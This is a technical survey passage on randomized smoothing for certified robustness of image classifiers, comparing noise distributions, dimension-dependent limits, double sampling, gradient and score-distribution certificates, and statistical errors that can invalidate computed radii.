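| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
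| Uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| Uniform, with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10 the gap at radius 1.0 was 59% to 39%. Other noises with cubical level sets matched uniform noise after tuning, and noises with other level sets did worse. The comparison is less fair at radius 4.0 than at 1.0, because the search went up to a standard deviation of 3.5 for cubical noises but only 1.5 for the others. Stability training, which penalizes the network when its predictions on clean and noisy copies differ, added 14 points at radius 4.0, more than the 11 points gained by replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise.

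Most of the advantage of uniform noise comes from the network. Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with simpler networks. A fully connected network, whose design ignores which pixels are neighbours, was equally accurate under all three noises at the same standard deviation. Uniform noise still certified more images with this network, but its lead was smaller. AlexNet, an early image network, was more accurate under uniform noise, and the difference was larger with a modern Wide ResNet.

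They then rotated the noise in the 3,072-dimensional image space before adding it, and the accuracy difference disappeared. Rotating the images instead reduced the difference but did not remove it. A rotation mixes thousands of independent values into the noise at each pixel, making it nearly Gaussian, so the network seems to benefit from noise that has a sharp limit at each pixel. Because the rotation changes neither the volume nor the standard deviation of the noise, no theorem about shapes alone could have predicted the size of this effect.

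### Why spherical noises tie

Against ℓ2 shifts, the crystal is a ball, so Yang and colleagues tested several noises with spherical level sets. After tuning, these matched the Gaussian but did not beat it. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, explain much of this for noise with density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^\eta/(2\tau^\eta)}$. The exponent $\eta$ is 2 for Gaussian noise, and $\tau$ sets the width. They choose $\tau$ so that every exponent gives the same standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate. For large $d$, the probability required for radius $R$ is then approximately

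$$p=F_d\!\left(\frac12+\frac{R}{2\sigma\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $F_d$ is the Beta distribution function from the level set method. The exponent has dropped out, and as $d$ grows the expression approaches $\Phi(R/\sigma)$, the Gaussian rule.

The exponent cannot matter much. If the noise has density $m(s)$ at length $s$, the length has a density proportional to $s^{d-1}m(s)$. At the most common length, the fall of $\ln m$ balances the growth of $\ln s^{d-1}$, so $\ln m$ falls at a rate of $(d-1)/s$ whatever the formula for $m$. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.5$, the typical length is 27.7 and the rate is 111 per unit of distance. Almost all the noise has nearly this length, and a shift changes a noisy copy's distance from the centre only slightly. The likelihood ratio therefore depends almost entirely on this rate, which is the same for every spherical noise with the same typical length.

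The argument fails if the length of the noise varies a lot. Shu and colleagues tested this with a family of distributions whose density includes the factor $\|z\|^{-3060}$ on CIFAR-10 and a correspondingly large power on ImageNet. This factor concentrates more of the noise near the image. On CIFAR-10, the length varies by about 20% with this factor and $\eta=2$, compared with 1.3% for a Gaussian. The table gives certified accuracy for the best of three noise levels.

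| Noise | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 2.0 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 21.5% | 6.8% | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Gaussian | 21.5% | 6.8% | 38.0% | 21.5% |
| Exponent 8 | 21.6% | 6.7% | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Centre-weighted, exponent 2 | 20.2% | 5.5% | 35.2% | 18.8% |
| Centre-weighted, exponent 8 | 20.6% | 6.6% | 36.8% | 20.7% |

These certificates also use a second measured probability, but Shu and colleagues report that the noise has a similar effect when $p$ is the only information. Gaussian noise certified more images even though the networks had been trained on centre-weighted noise with exponent 2, which should have favoured that noise. Centre-weighted noise approached the Gaussian result only as the exponent grew. They conclude that the Gaussian result is probably an upper limit for the centre-weighted family.

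### Claims of a better ℓ2 noise

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. They argued that Gaussian noise is inefficient because almost all of it lies in a thin shell far from the image, and that samples nearer the image would be easier to classify. They multiplied the Gaussian density by $\|z\|^{-k}$, with $k=500$ on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet. This raised certified accuracy by one to three points at every radius they listed, for example from 43% to 46% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 39% on ImageNet at radius 1.0.

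Yang and colleagues trained a network for each noise, while Zhang and colleagues reused the Gaussian-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues. Reusing them should have put the new noise at a disadvantage, since Yang and colleagues found that networks classify best under the noise they trained on.

The size of the gain is hard to explain, because the noise that Zhang and colleagues tested is almost Gaussian. They widened it to match the Gaussian's average length, so it was no nearer the image on average. On CIFAR-10, its shell was about 9% thicker than the Gaussian's, at 0.77 standard deviations instead of 0.71, while the typical length was 55 standard deviations. By the argument above, this difference should barely affect the radius at a given $p$. Yang and colleagues also report that concentrating noise at the centre either leaves the radius unchanged or reduces it.

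The sampling may be part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues report drawing 100,000 samples for their confidence bound. For nearly Gaussian noise, the margin in their method would then limit the radius to about 2.5σ, yet they report 10% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 3.5, with networks trained at $\sigma$ of at most 1. They must have used many more samples for the integral or subtracted less than the full margin. The gains of a few points are therefore weak evidence against the Gaussian.

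On ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 1.0, their centre-weighted Laplace noise certified 42% of images, against 41% for plain Laplace noise and 49% for Yang and colleagues' uniform noise. The comparison is fair because both groups used the same type of network and their Laplace baselines differ by one point. Changing the shape of the level sets helped far more than moving noise towards the centre. On CIFAR-10, a density that mixes two norms raised certified accuracy from 42% to 47% for ℓ∞ shifts of 4 brightness levels, and from 25% to 32% for shifts of 8. Yang and colleagues did not test this mixed noise, but they found that spherical noise beat the other shapes they tried against ℓ∞ shifts.

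The second challenge came in 2022, when Hong and colleagues used UniCR to compare noises. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits for each of 14 values of $\beta$, using noise with independent coordinates, each with density proportional to $e^{-|t/\alpha|^\beta}$. Their robustness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Against ℓ2 shifts, $\beta=2.25$ scored 2.208 and the Gaussian, $\beta=2$, scored 2.198. They concluded that Gaussian noise is not optimal, but the gain of 0.010 is less than a sixth of the unexplained gap between the Gaussian's ℓ1 and ℓ2 scores in the same experiment.

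Against ℓ1 shifts, $\beta=0.75$ scored 2.84, Laplace noise 2.74, and $\beta=5$, the closest to uniform noise, 1.89. This looks like the reverse of Yang and colleagues' result, but the difference comes largely from the set-up, which used standard deviations of at most 1 and only 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Under these limits, a unanimous vote certifies at most 3.03 with Laplace noise, 2.46 with Gaussian noise and 1.71 with uniform noise. The Laplace and Gaussian scores are about nine tenths of these maximums, so on such easy images the experiment mostly measures how large a radius a unanimous vote can certify.

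Hong and colleagues also tuned the noise for each image separately, starting from a Gaussian. This raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 from 38.6% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.8% to 62.6% on ImageNet. The search changes the width of the noise as well as its shape, and tuning the width alone is known to produce large gains. As with tuning only the width for each image, the resulting radii are not certificates for the tuned program. The 38.6% Gaussian baseline on CIFAR-10, based on 4,000 copies and 500 images, is also below the 43% that Zhang and colleagues measured with the same method and more copies.

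Later work repeats this pattern. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) trained a network for each setting of the same family and concluded that neither Gaussian nor Laplace noise is optimal, but its curves of radius against $p$ show the Gaussian ahead at most values of $p$ for all three norms. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives different pixels different amounts of noise. A fixed pattern improved certified accuracy only slightly and sometimes lowered it on CIFAR-10. Tuning the noise to a whole dataset helped modestly, and tuning it to each input worked best. Sun and colleagues likewise keep Gaussian noise and improve results by varying its width. The larger recent improvements have thus come from adapting the noise to the image rather than from a new density.

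### A limit for every noise

Spherical noise loses a factor of $\sqrt d$ against ℓ∞ shifts. Yang and colleagues prove that no other noise can avoid this loss if the certificate uses only $p$ and the smoothing meets their definition of useful. That definition has two conditions and allows the noise to depend on the input.

1. If a classifier returns a class with probability at least $\tfrac12+s$ around one input, it still returns that class with probability at least $\tfrac12$ around every input closer than $r$.
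2. For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some classifier has a probability of returning a class that differs by at least $a$ between them.

Robustness alone would be easy, since extremely wide noise gives almost the same vote everywhere. The second condition rules this out by requiring the noise to leave distant inputs distinguishable. When $s/a$ is below a fixed constant, the theorem limits the radius in the ℓq norm to

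$$r\ \le\ C\,\min\!\big(1,\ d^{\,1/q-1/2}\big)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $d$. For the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the limit is a constant. For the ℓ∞ norm it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. Yang and colleagues write that Gaussian noise reaches this order for every norm. This is true for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.6$, for example, its radius is 0.25 for the ℓ2 norm and $0.25/\sqrt d$ for the ℓ∞ norm, and it satisfies the second condition with $a=0.38$. For the ℓ1 norm its radius is also 0.25, but it fails the second condition, because a shift of ℓ1 size 1 spread evenly over all coordinates has an ℓ2 length of only $1/\sqrt d$ and is almost undetectable. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 in each coordinate meets both conditions for the ℓ1 norm, with a radius of 0.2 at $p=0.6$ and $a=0.39$. A better noise can improve only the constant.

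The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to the distribution of its noisy copies. The map must send nearby inputs to distributions that overlap heavily and distant inputs to distributions that differ. Changing all $d$ numbers in an input by a small amount has the same ℓ∞ size as changing only one of them by that amount, but a detector can combine the evidence from all the changes in a noisy copy and detect the change about $\sqrt d$ times better. The proof uses the cotype of a normed space, a quantity from geometry, to show that no choice of distributions can prevent this growth.

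The second condition applies to every pair of inputs at distance 1, including two photographs that differ in a single number, which no useful classifier needs to tell apart. It is therefore stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it very mild because the classifier that separates the two inputs can be arbitrary. Real images of different classes differ in many pixels. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=3.2$, two ImageNet-sized pictures that differ by a tenth of the brightness range everywhere remain almost perfectly distinguishable, although one fully changed number is hard to detect. The averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues relies on the same fact. If the noise grows in proportion to the resolution, so does the ℓ2 radius, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. At high enough resolution, such noise violates the second condition, so the theorem does not rule it out.

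In practice, networks have made little use of this gap. Yang and colleagues obtained ℓ1 radii of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as expected from the limit, and Zhang and colleagues obtained no useful certificates on ImageNet against ℓ∞ shifts.

Two other papers from 2020 reach related limits. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, bound the size of the noise instead of the radius. To certify radius $r$ in the ℓq norm, for $q$ above 2, when the winning class leads by a share $g$ of the votes, the noise in 99% of pixels must have an average square of at least the order of

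$$d^{\,1-2/q}\,r^2\,\frac{1-g}{g^2}$$

For the ℓ∞ norm, the typical noise per pixel therefore grows like $\sqrt d$. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually hide the useful information in an image. This does not follow from the bound, because a network can combine many noisy pixels, which is why Yang and colleagues call the result indirect evidence.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, bound the radius directly, but only for certain families of noise. For a large class of noises with independent, identically distributed coordinates, the ℓq radius for $q > 2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/q}$, the rate for Gaussian noise. They also prove that the Gaussian is best up to a constant factor within the generalized Gaussian family, which Hong and colleagues later tuned. With uniform noise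 the ℓq radius shrinks faster, like $1/d^{1-1/q}$ on a cube and $1/d$ on an ℓ1 ball. The noise that certifies the largest ℓ1 radius therefore has an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks like $1/d$.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that there are only two classes, though it covers the usual multiclass certificates because these bound the probabilities of the top two classes separately. It also assumes that the certificate uses only $p$, so the limit does not apply to methods that measure more about the base classifier.

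## Does measuring more than one probability help?

The fixed-shift bound allows for every classifier with the given $p$, and most of those are very different from the one in use. Measuring another probability rules some of them out, so the worst case among the rest cannot be worse than before. But the noisy copies must then be enough to estimate several probabilities, and the worst-classifier stage has another threshold to find.

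### One more fact, one more threshold

Suppose the input is a single yes-or-no value, and the noise keeps it with probability 0.8 and flips it otherwise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the classifier returns $c$ on the original value and on the flipped one. If $p=0.8a+0.2b=0.9$, the probability of $c$ after the input is flipped, $0.2a+0.8b$, could be as low as 0.6, when $a=1$ and $b=0.5$. Suppose the same classifier also returns $c$ with probability $Q=0.6a+0.4b=0.86$ under a probing noise, used only for measurement, that keeps the value with probability 0.6. Then only $a=0.94$ and $b=0.74$ fit both results, and the probability of $c$ after the input is flipped is 0.78.

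For larger inputs two measurements do not settle everything, and one needs a rule for the worst case. Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé generalized the Neyman–Pearson lemma in 1952 to several constraints. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ be the densities of the smoothing noise and the probing noises around the original input, and $\mu_\delta$ the density of the smoothing noise after the shift. The worst classifier returns $c$ where

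$$\mu_\delta(z)<k_1\mu_1(z)+\dots+k_n\mu_n(z)$$

with one multiplier $k_i$ for each measured probability. The proof is the swapping argument again, with the weighted sum in place of $\kappa\mu$. As with a single multiplier, a badly chosen set of multipliers gives a weaker bound but never a false one.

Estimation errors now need more care. In the example, the share after the change is $3Q-2p$, so underestimating $p$ makes the bound too high. The safe choice is a lower confidence bound for a probability with a positive multiplier and an upper confidence bound for one with a negative multiplier. If $p$ lies between 0.89 and 0.91 and $Q$ between 0.85 and 0.87, the safe value is $3\times0.85-2\times0.91=0.73$.

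### Double sampling, step by step

Li and colleagues introduced double sampling randomized smoothing, which applies this lemma with one probing noise. The smoothed classifier still votes under the smoothing noise alone, so the probing noise does not change its predictions. The smoothing noise is the centre-weighted Gaussian, whose density includes a negative power of the noise vector's length. On ImageNet, the probing noise is the same distribution restricted to noise vectors no longer than $T$.

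1. Run the classifier on 50,000 copies with each noise and compute a confidence interval for $p$ and one for $Q$, each with failure probability $\alpha/2$.
2. Choose a shift length $r$. Both noises are spherical, so one direction is enough.
3. Find the pair $(p,Q)$ inside the two intervals that gives the lowest fixed-shift bound. Li and colleagues prove that the bound is a convex function of the pair and that the worst pair lies on the edge of the rectangle, so a search along the edges finds it.
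4. Find the two multipliers for this pair, compute the bound, and compare it with one half.
5. Bisect over $r$, repeating steps 3 and 4.

The cut-off makes step 4 easy. Let $S$ be the probability that the smoothing noise is no longer than $T$. Short copies that receive $c$ then have total probability $SQ$, and long copies that receive $c$ have $p-SQ$. The worst classifier meets each total separately by assigning $c$ to the copies with the lowest likelihood ratio, so two separate binary searches find the two thresholds. Each evaluation is a one-dimensional integral. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, where networks make more mistakes on short noise, a narrower version of the smoothing noise worked better as the probe. With that probe, the threshold varies with the length of the noise, and the two totals can no longer be handled separately.

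In principle, a single probing noise is enough to find the exact radius. If it covers precisely the region where the classifier returns $c$, then $Q=1$ shows that the classifier returns $c$ throughout the region, and $p$ shows that it returns $c$ nowhere else. But building this noise requires knowing the region.

### The √d growth and its assumption

Li and colleagues prove that double sampling can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$ for large enough $d$. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma$, which does not shrink as the image gets larger. The limit on smoothing with $p$ alone does not apply, because the certificate also uses $Q$.

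The theorem assumes concentration, meaning that a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise is shorter than $T$ and the classifier returns the right class on essentially every noisy copy with such noise. Then $Q=1$, and after the input is shifted, the classifier still returns that class on at least the noisy copies that land within $T$ of the original input.

In high dimensions a shift of length $r$ is almost perpendicular to the noise, so it adds about $r^2$ to a copy's squared distance from the original. The squared length of Gaussian noise has mean $d\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. Once $r^2$ exceeds a few standard deviations, nearly all copies leave the ball, so this argument gives a radius that grows only like $d^{1/4}$. The squared length of the centre-weighted noise varies by a constant fraction of its mean, and its median is below the mean. In the ImageNet setting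 the median is 8% below $d\sigma^2$, so if $T^2 = d\sigma^2$, more than half of the copies stay inside the ball until $r$ reaches about $0.29\,\sigma\sqrt d$.

Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy the assumption for a significant share of inputs, but no sample can establish that it does. If all 50,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $Q$ is about 0.9998. The classifier could still be wrong on the remaining 0.02%. If those errors lie where the noise points furthest along the shift, a shift of about $3.6\sigma$ ties the vote, whatever the dimension. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about $3.6\sigma$, whereas the theorem gives $7.8\sigma$ at ImageNet size. Simulations by Li and colleagues also show that sampling error quickly suppresses the radius's growth with dimension.

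### What double sampling gains in practice

Double sampling can still help when the network's errors on an image fall mostly on long noise vectors, since $p$ alone may give that image a small radius. The table shows certified accuracy with 100,000 copies in total, for networks trained on noisy images and for networks also trained to answer consistently across noisy copies. "Both" means $p$ and $Q$.

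| Images and training | Measured | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noisy images | $p$ | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| | Both | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet, consistency | $p$ | 49.8% | 36.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| | Both | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | $p$ | 41.3% | 18.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| | Both | 42.7% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
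| CIFAR-10, consistency | $p$ | 50.9% | 32.3% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| | Both | 52.5% | 35.2% | 15.3% | 6.5% |

The gains hold at an equal number of network runs, but every row of the table uses centre-weighted noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training does as well or slightly better using $p$ alone. Even the Gaussian networks of Cohen and colleagues, which were trained more simply, certified more ImageNet images at radii 1.0 and 3.0 than the first two rows.

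Training may explain part of the shortfall. On an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise but smoothed with the centre-weighted noise, double sampling roughly doubled the radius. Training on the centre-weighted noise raised certified accuracy but reduced the benefit of double sampling. No existing training method is designed to produce a high $Q$.

Shu and colleagues changed the exponent in the centre-weighted density and gained up to 6.4 percentage points on ImageNet over the noise of Li and colleagues. A smaller exponent is better in theory, when $Q$ is exactly 1, but real networks do not concentrate perfectly and do better with a larger one. With the new exponent, the centre-weighted noise performed close to Gaussian noise, but no better.

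### The gradient of the vote

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) measures how fast the share of votes for $c$ changes around the input, instead of adding a second noise. For Gaussian smoothing, the gradient $g$ of this share is the average of $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ over the noise, with copies that don't receive $c$ counted as zero. The votes used to estimate $p$ can therefore also be used to estimate $g$.

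Consider a shift of length $\sigma r$ in the direction $v$. Let $t$ be the noise along $v$ and $s$ the noise along the part of $g$ perpendicular to $v$, both in units of $\sigma$. The likelihood ratio is $e^{rt-r^2/2}$, and the generalized lemma compares it with $k_0+k_1t+k_2s$. Solving for $s$, the worst classifier returns $c$ where $s>-c(t)$, with

$$c(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2e^{rt}$$

Three equations fix the three unknowns:

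$$\int\varphi(t)\,\Phi(c(t))\,dt=p,\qquad \int t\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(c(t))\,dt=\sigma\,v\cdot g,$$
$$\int\varphi(t)\,\varphi(c(t))\,dt=\sigma\,\|g-(v\cdot g)v\|_2$$

The share after the shift is $\int\varphi(t-r)\,\Phi(c(t))\,dt$. In practice one uses lower bounds for the right-hand sides of the equations. If $c_1$ is negative, the equation for $v\cdot g$ needs an upper bound instead, so the procedure drops that equation and sets $c_1$ to zero.

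For ℓ2 shifts the worst direction is opposite to the gradient, so $s$ disappears. A rising exponential lies below a straight line only between two crossing points, so the worst classifier returns $c$ in a slab $w_2<t<w_1$ instead of a half-space. The slab and the radius $R=\sigma r$ follow from

$$\Phi(w_1)-\Phi(w_2)=p,\qquad \varphi(w_1)-\varphi(w_2)=\sigma\|g\|_2,\qquad \Phi(w_1-r)-\Phi(w_2-r)=\tfrac12$$

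(The published version has the two densities in the middle equation the other way round, which would describe a shift along the gradient.) The largest possible gradient makes the slab a half-space and gives the usual radius. A gradient of zero gives the largest gain:

| $p$ | Radius from $p$ alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.948 | 1.63σ | 1.94σ |
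| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

Sampling error removes much of this gain. Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which Mohapatra and colleagues estimate from the inner product of two averages over separate sets of copies, so that the independent errors largely cancel. By their formulas, 200,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image typically give an upper bound of about $0.04/\sigma$ on the length, even if the true gradient is zero. The gradient can't be longer than that anyway when $p$ is 0.983 or higher, so the measurement adds nothing for those images. In their experiments the ℓ2 gain was marginal.

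ℓ1 shifts benefit in the opposite case, when the gradient is large but spread over many coordinates. The worst ℓ1 shift changes the coordinate with the largest gradient component, and such a shift may be almost perpendicular to the gradient. The certificate needs the gradient's length and its largest component, and the number of copies required for the largest component grows only with the logarithm of $d$. Mohapatra and colleagues report significant gains on CIFAR-10 for ℓ1 shifts and for ℓ2 shifts confined to the red colour channel, using 200,000 copies there and 1.25 million on ImageNet. The ℓ1 results still fall short of uniform noise, but uniform noise does poorly against ℓ2 shifts, so the method suits systems that must resist both.

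The ℓ∞ certificate needs the sum of the components' absolute values, and the number of samples it requires grows in proportion to $d$. Even 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 image gave only a small gain.

### Many probing noises

The slab uses only the first derivative. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, so $p$ and enough derivatives would give the exact radius for any norm. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) obtains a similar result for other smoothing noises by adding probes.

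Their main example shows how loose a certificate based on $p$ alone can be. Suppose the smoothing noise is uniform on a ball, and the other class occupies only a very thin cone with its tip at the input. Nearly every noisy copy is then classified as $c$, before and after any small shift. In the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, though, a ball shifted by a tenth of its radius overlaps the old ball in only 0.6% of its volume. Since $p$ alone doesn't rule out the other class everywhere outside the old ball, the certificate guarantees $c$ only 0.6% of the votes, when its true share is almost 100%.

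With enough probes, the gap closes. The proof covers space with a grid of small cubes, probes each with uniform noise, and counts only the cubes that lie wholly in the region classified as $c$. This amounts to mapping the classifier, and the number of probes grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge can reduce that number sharply. For example, if the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at the input, the probabilities under two uniform noises of different radii determine the cone's angle and hence the exact certificate.

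Ettedgui and colleagues also tested whether using $p$ alone is a limitation for real networks. In theory, if $p$ rises as the noise ball grows, the single-noise certificate cannot be exact. When they enlarged the noise radius by 0.05, the estimate of $p$ rose for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. This is weak evidence, because if the two true probabilities were equal, sampling noise alone would make the estimate rise about half the time.

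This analysis has not produced a working certificate. Finding the multipliers is a hard optimization problem, and every step needs new integrals. With uniform probes, the densities are constant on each overlap, so $n$ probes give at most $2^n$ candidate regions, which can all be tried when $n$ is small. With Gaussian probes and spherical smoothing noise, the integrals can be estimated by sampling in two dimensions. The claim that several noises can never do worse than one also assumes exact probabilities. In practice, the probes have to split a fixed number of noisy copies, and $\alpha$, among them.

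### The spread of confidence scores

A network usually gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and vote counting discards it. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, smooth by averaging the scores, and certify that the winning class's average stays above a threshold such as one half. Knowing only the average, one has to assume a score of 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere. They measure the whole distribution instead. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the score is at least $s_j$, for levels $s_1<\dots<s_n$, and let $s_0=0$. After a shift of length $R$, the average score is at least

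$$\sum_j(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j)-\frac R\sigma\right)$$

This certificate uses many measured probabilities without adding a threshold search. For each level $s_j$, whether the score is at least $s_j$ is a yes-or-no question whose worst case is a half-space. The boundaries of these half-spaces are all perpendicular to the shift, and the half-spaces are nested, so one classifier whose score decreases in steps along the shift attains every worst case at once. Bisection over $R$ gives the radius.

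Suppose the score is 0.9 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest. The average score, 0.70, gives a radius of 0.52σ. Using the full distribution of scores gives 1.09σ, because the score never falls below 0.4. With 100,000 copies, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality lowers every $p_j$ by 0.0062. This reduces the radius to 0.92σ, which is still larger than the 0.51σ from the average. But if the score is exactly 0.55 on every copy, the true radius is infinite, and the same number of copies certifies only 1.17σ. With two classes, counting votes would certify 3.81σ for the same network, since every copy votes for $c$.

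Kumar and colleagues found significantly higher certified accuracy with the distribution than with the average on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 100,000 copies and the networks of Cohen and colleagues.

### Divergences and full information

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues published a framework in 2020 that instead fixes the classifier's behaviour under the smoothing noise and searches over shifted noise distributions. An f-divergence measures how far a distribution is from the smoothing noise by averaging a convex function $f$ of the likelihood ratio.

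1. For each chosen $f$, work out a limit $\epsilon$ that the divergence cannot exceed for any allowed shift.
2. Find the distribution within that limit that is worst for the classifier.

The dual of step 2 has two unknowns, $\lambda$ and $\tau$. Let $\phi$ be 1 on a copy that gets the winning class, −1 on one that gets the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0,\ \tau}\ \tau-\lambda\epsilon-\mathbb E\big[f^*_\lambda(\tau-\phi)\big]\ \ge\ 0,\qquad f^*_\lambda(u)=\max_{r\ge0}\,\big(ur-\lambda f(r)\big)$$

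*CRFL* (2021), which smooths the weights of a network that many users train together, writes the average as three terms weighted by the probabilities of the winner, the runner-up and the rest. If $\phi$ is a detailed score instead, the average depends on the score's whole distribution, and the number of unknowns does not grow.

The weakness is step 1. With Gaussian noise, two classes and $p=0.948$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence ($f(r)=r\ln r$) gives a radius of $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(4p(1-p))}=1.27\sigma$, while the exact radius is 1.63σ. The hockey-stick divergences give the exact radius, but they are hard to compute, and Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues note that someone has to derive the limits by hand for each noise and norm. For densities that depend on an ℓq norm, derivations existed only for shifts measured in the same norm.

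The full-information version includes more of the base classifier's behaviour in the optimization. Yang and colleagues say it computes many moments of the classifier and is about 100 times slower than certificates that use $p$ alone. Ettedgui and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (October 2026) removes much of the manual work of certifying robustness to attacks on both the training data and the input. It describes each source of noise and each kind of tampering separately and combines them by simple rules, so a new combination needs no new proof.

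### Where the cost falls

| Extra information | Copies per image | Thresholds | Worst shift | Gain after sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second noise | 100,000, split in two | Two, by separate bisections if the probe is cut off | One direction | Mostly 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, same noise |
| Gradient | 200,000 to 1.25 million | Two for ℓ2, three for other norms | Given by the gradient's norms | Marginal for ℓ2, significant for ℓ1 |
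| Many noises | Not tested | One per noise | One direction if all are spherical | Unknown |
| Score distribution | 100,000 | None | One direction | Clear, against the average score alone |
| f-divergences, full information | About 100 times slower overall | Two unknowns for one divergence | Replaced by a limit derived by hand | Slight |

The runner-up's probability is still the extra one that takes the least computation to measure, because it can be estimated from the same votes. Much of the 2026 work, including *RRISE* and the methods of Lin and colleagues and Zargarbashi and colleagues, aims to reduce sampling rather than measure more probabilities.

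## What can make a computed radius wrong?

The theorems behind the certified radius assume that the noise distribution is chosen in advance, that the noisy copies follow it exactly, and that arithmetic has unlimited precision. A program can break any of these assumptions with no sign of it in the output. A radius can also be wrong if the program's search misses the worst shift, or if the program estimates a threshold by sampling without including a margin for error.

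### Choosing the noise after seeing the votes

Suppose a program tries ten noise widths on one image, computes a lower confidence bound for each, and reports the largest radius. Each bound fails with probability at most 0.001, but picking the largest radius tends to select bounds that are too high. If the top class has a probability of exactly one half at every width, no radius is justified, yet the program certifies about 1% of such images, ten times the stated rate of 0.1%.

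One remedy is to split $\alpha$ among the ten widths, which gives each bound a failure probability of 0.0001. All ten bounds then hold at once with probability at least 0.999, so the program may pick any of them. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. Splitting requires fixing the candidates in advance. After an open-ended search over the width or shape of the noise, the program must draw fresh samples for the final bound, as CERTIFY does after guessing the class.

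Fresh samples correct the statistics, but the program may still choose a different noise width for an altered image. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the width for each image by gradient ascent on the radius and uses a memory bank to guard against this problem. No two regions conflicted in its experiments, but this is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker would submit an input close to a stored one.

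Tuning can also select a useless noise level. In the earlier example with the circle, the computed radius kept growing as the noise widened. Súkeník and colleagues point out that this happens whenever every class but one occupies a bounded region. The search also doesn't check whether the winning class is correct.

Sun and colleagues use a certified vote on the width, which avoids the conflict between nearby inputs. However, the deployed program has to repeat both votes for every prediction, so it can abstain at either one.

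### From one input to a test set

Because $\alpha$ applies to each input separately, about one certificate in a thousand may be false, and nothing in the output shows which one.

Cohen and colleagues convert this into a statement about a whole test set. Suppose that $Y$ of $m$ images pass at radius $r$, meaning that CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least $r$. An image whose true radius is too small, or whose true answer is wrong, passes with probability at most $\alpha$. The number of false passes therefore averages at most $\alpha m$, and Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent variables can exceed its average. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the true certified accuracy is at least

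$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac Ym-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right)$$

On ImageNet, 49% of 500 images passed at radius 0.5. With $\alpha=\rho=0.001$, the formula guarantees at least 48.0%. A direct binomial calculation allows at most four false passes at this confidence, which gives 48.2%. Both corrections are smaller than the standard error of about 2.2 points that comes from using 500 images to estimate accuracy on all images. With 10,000 images, the correction shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points.

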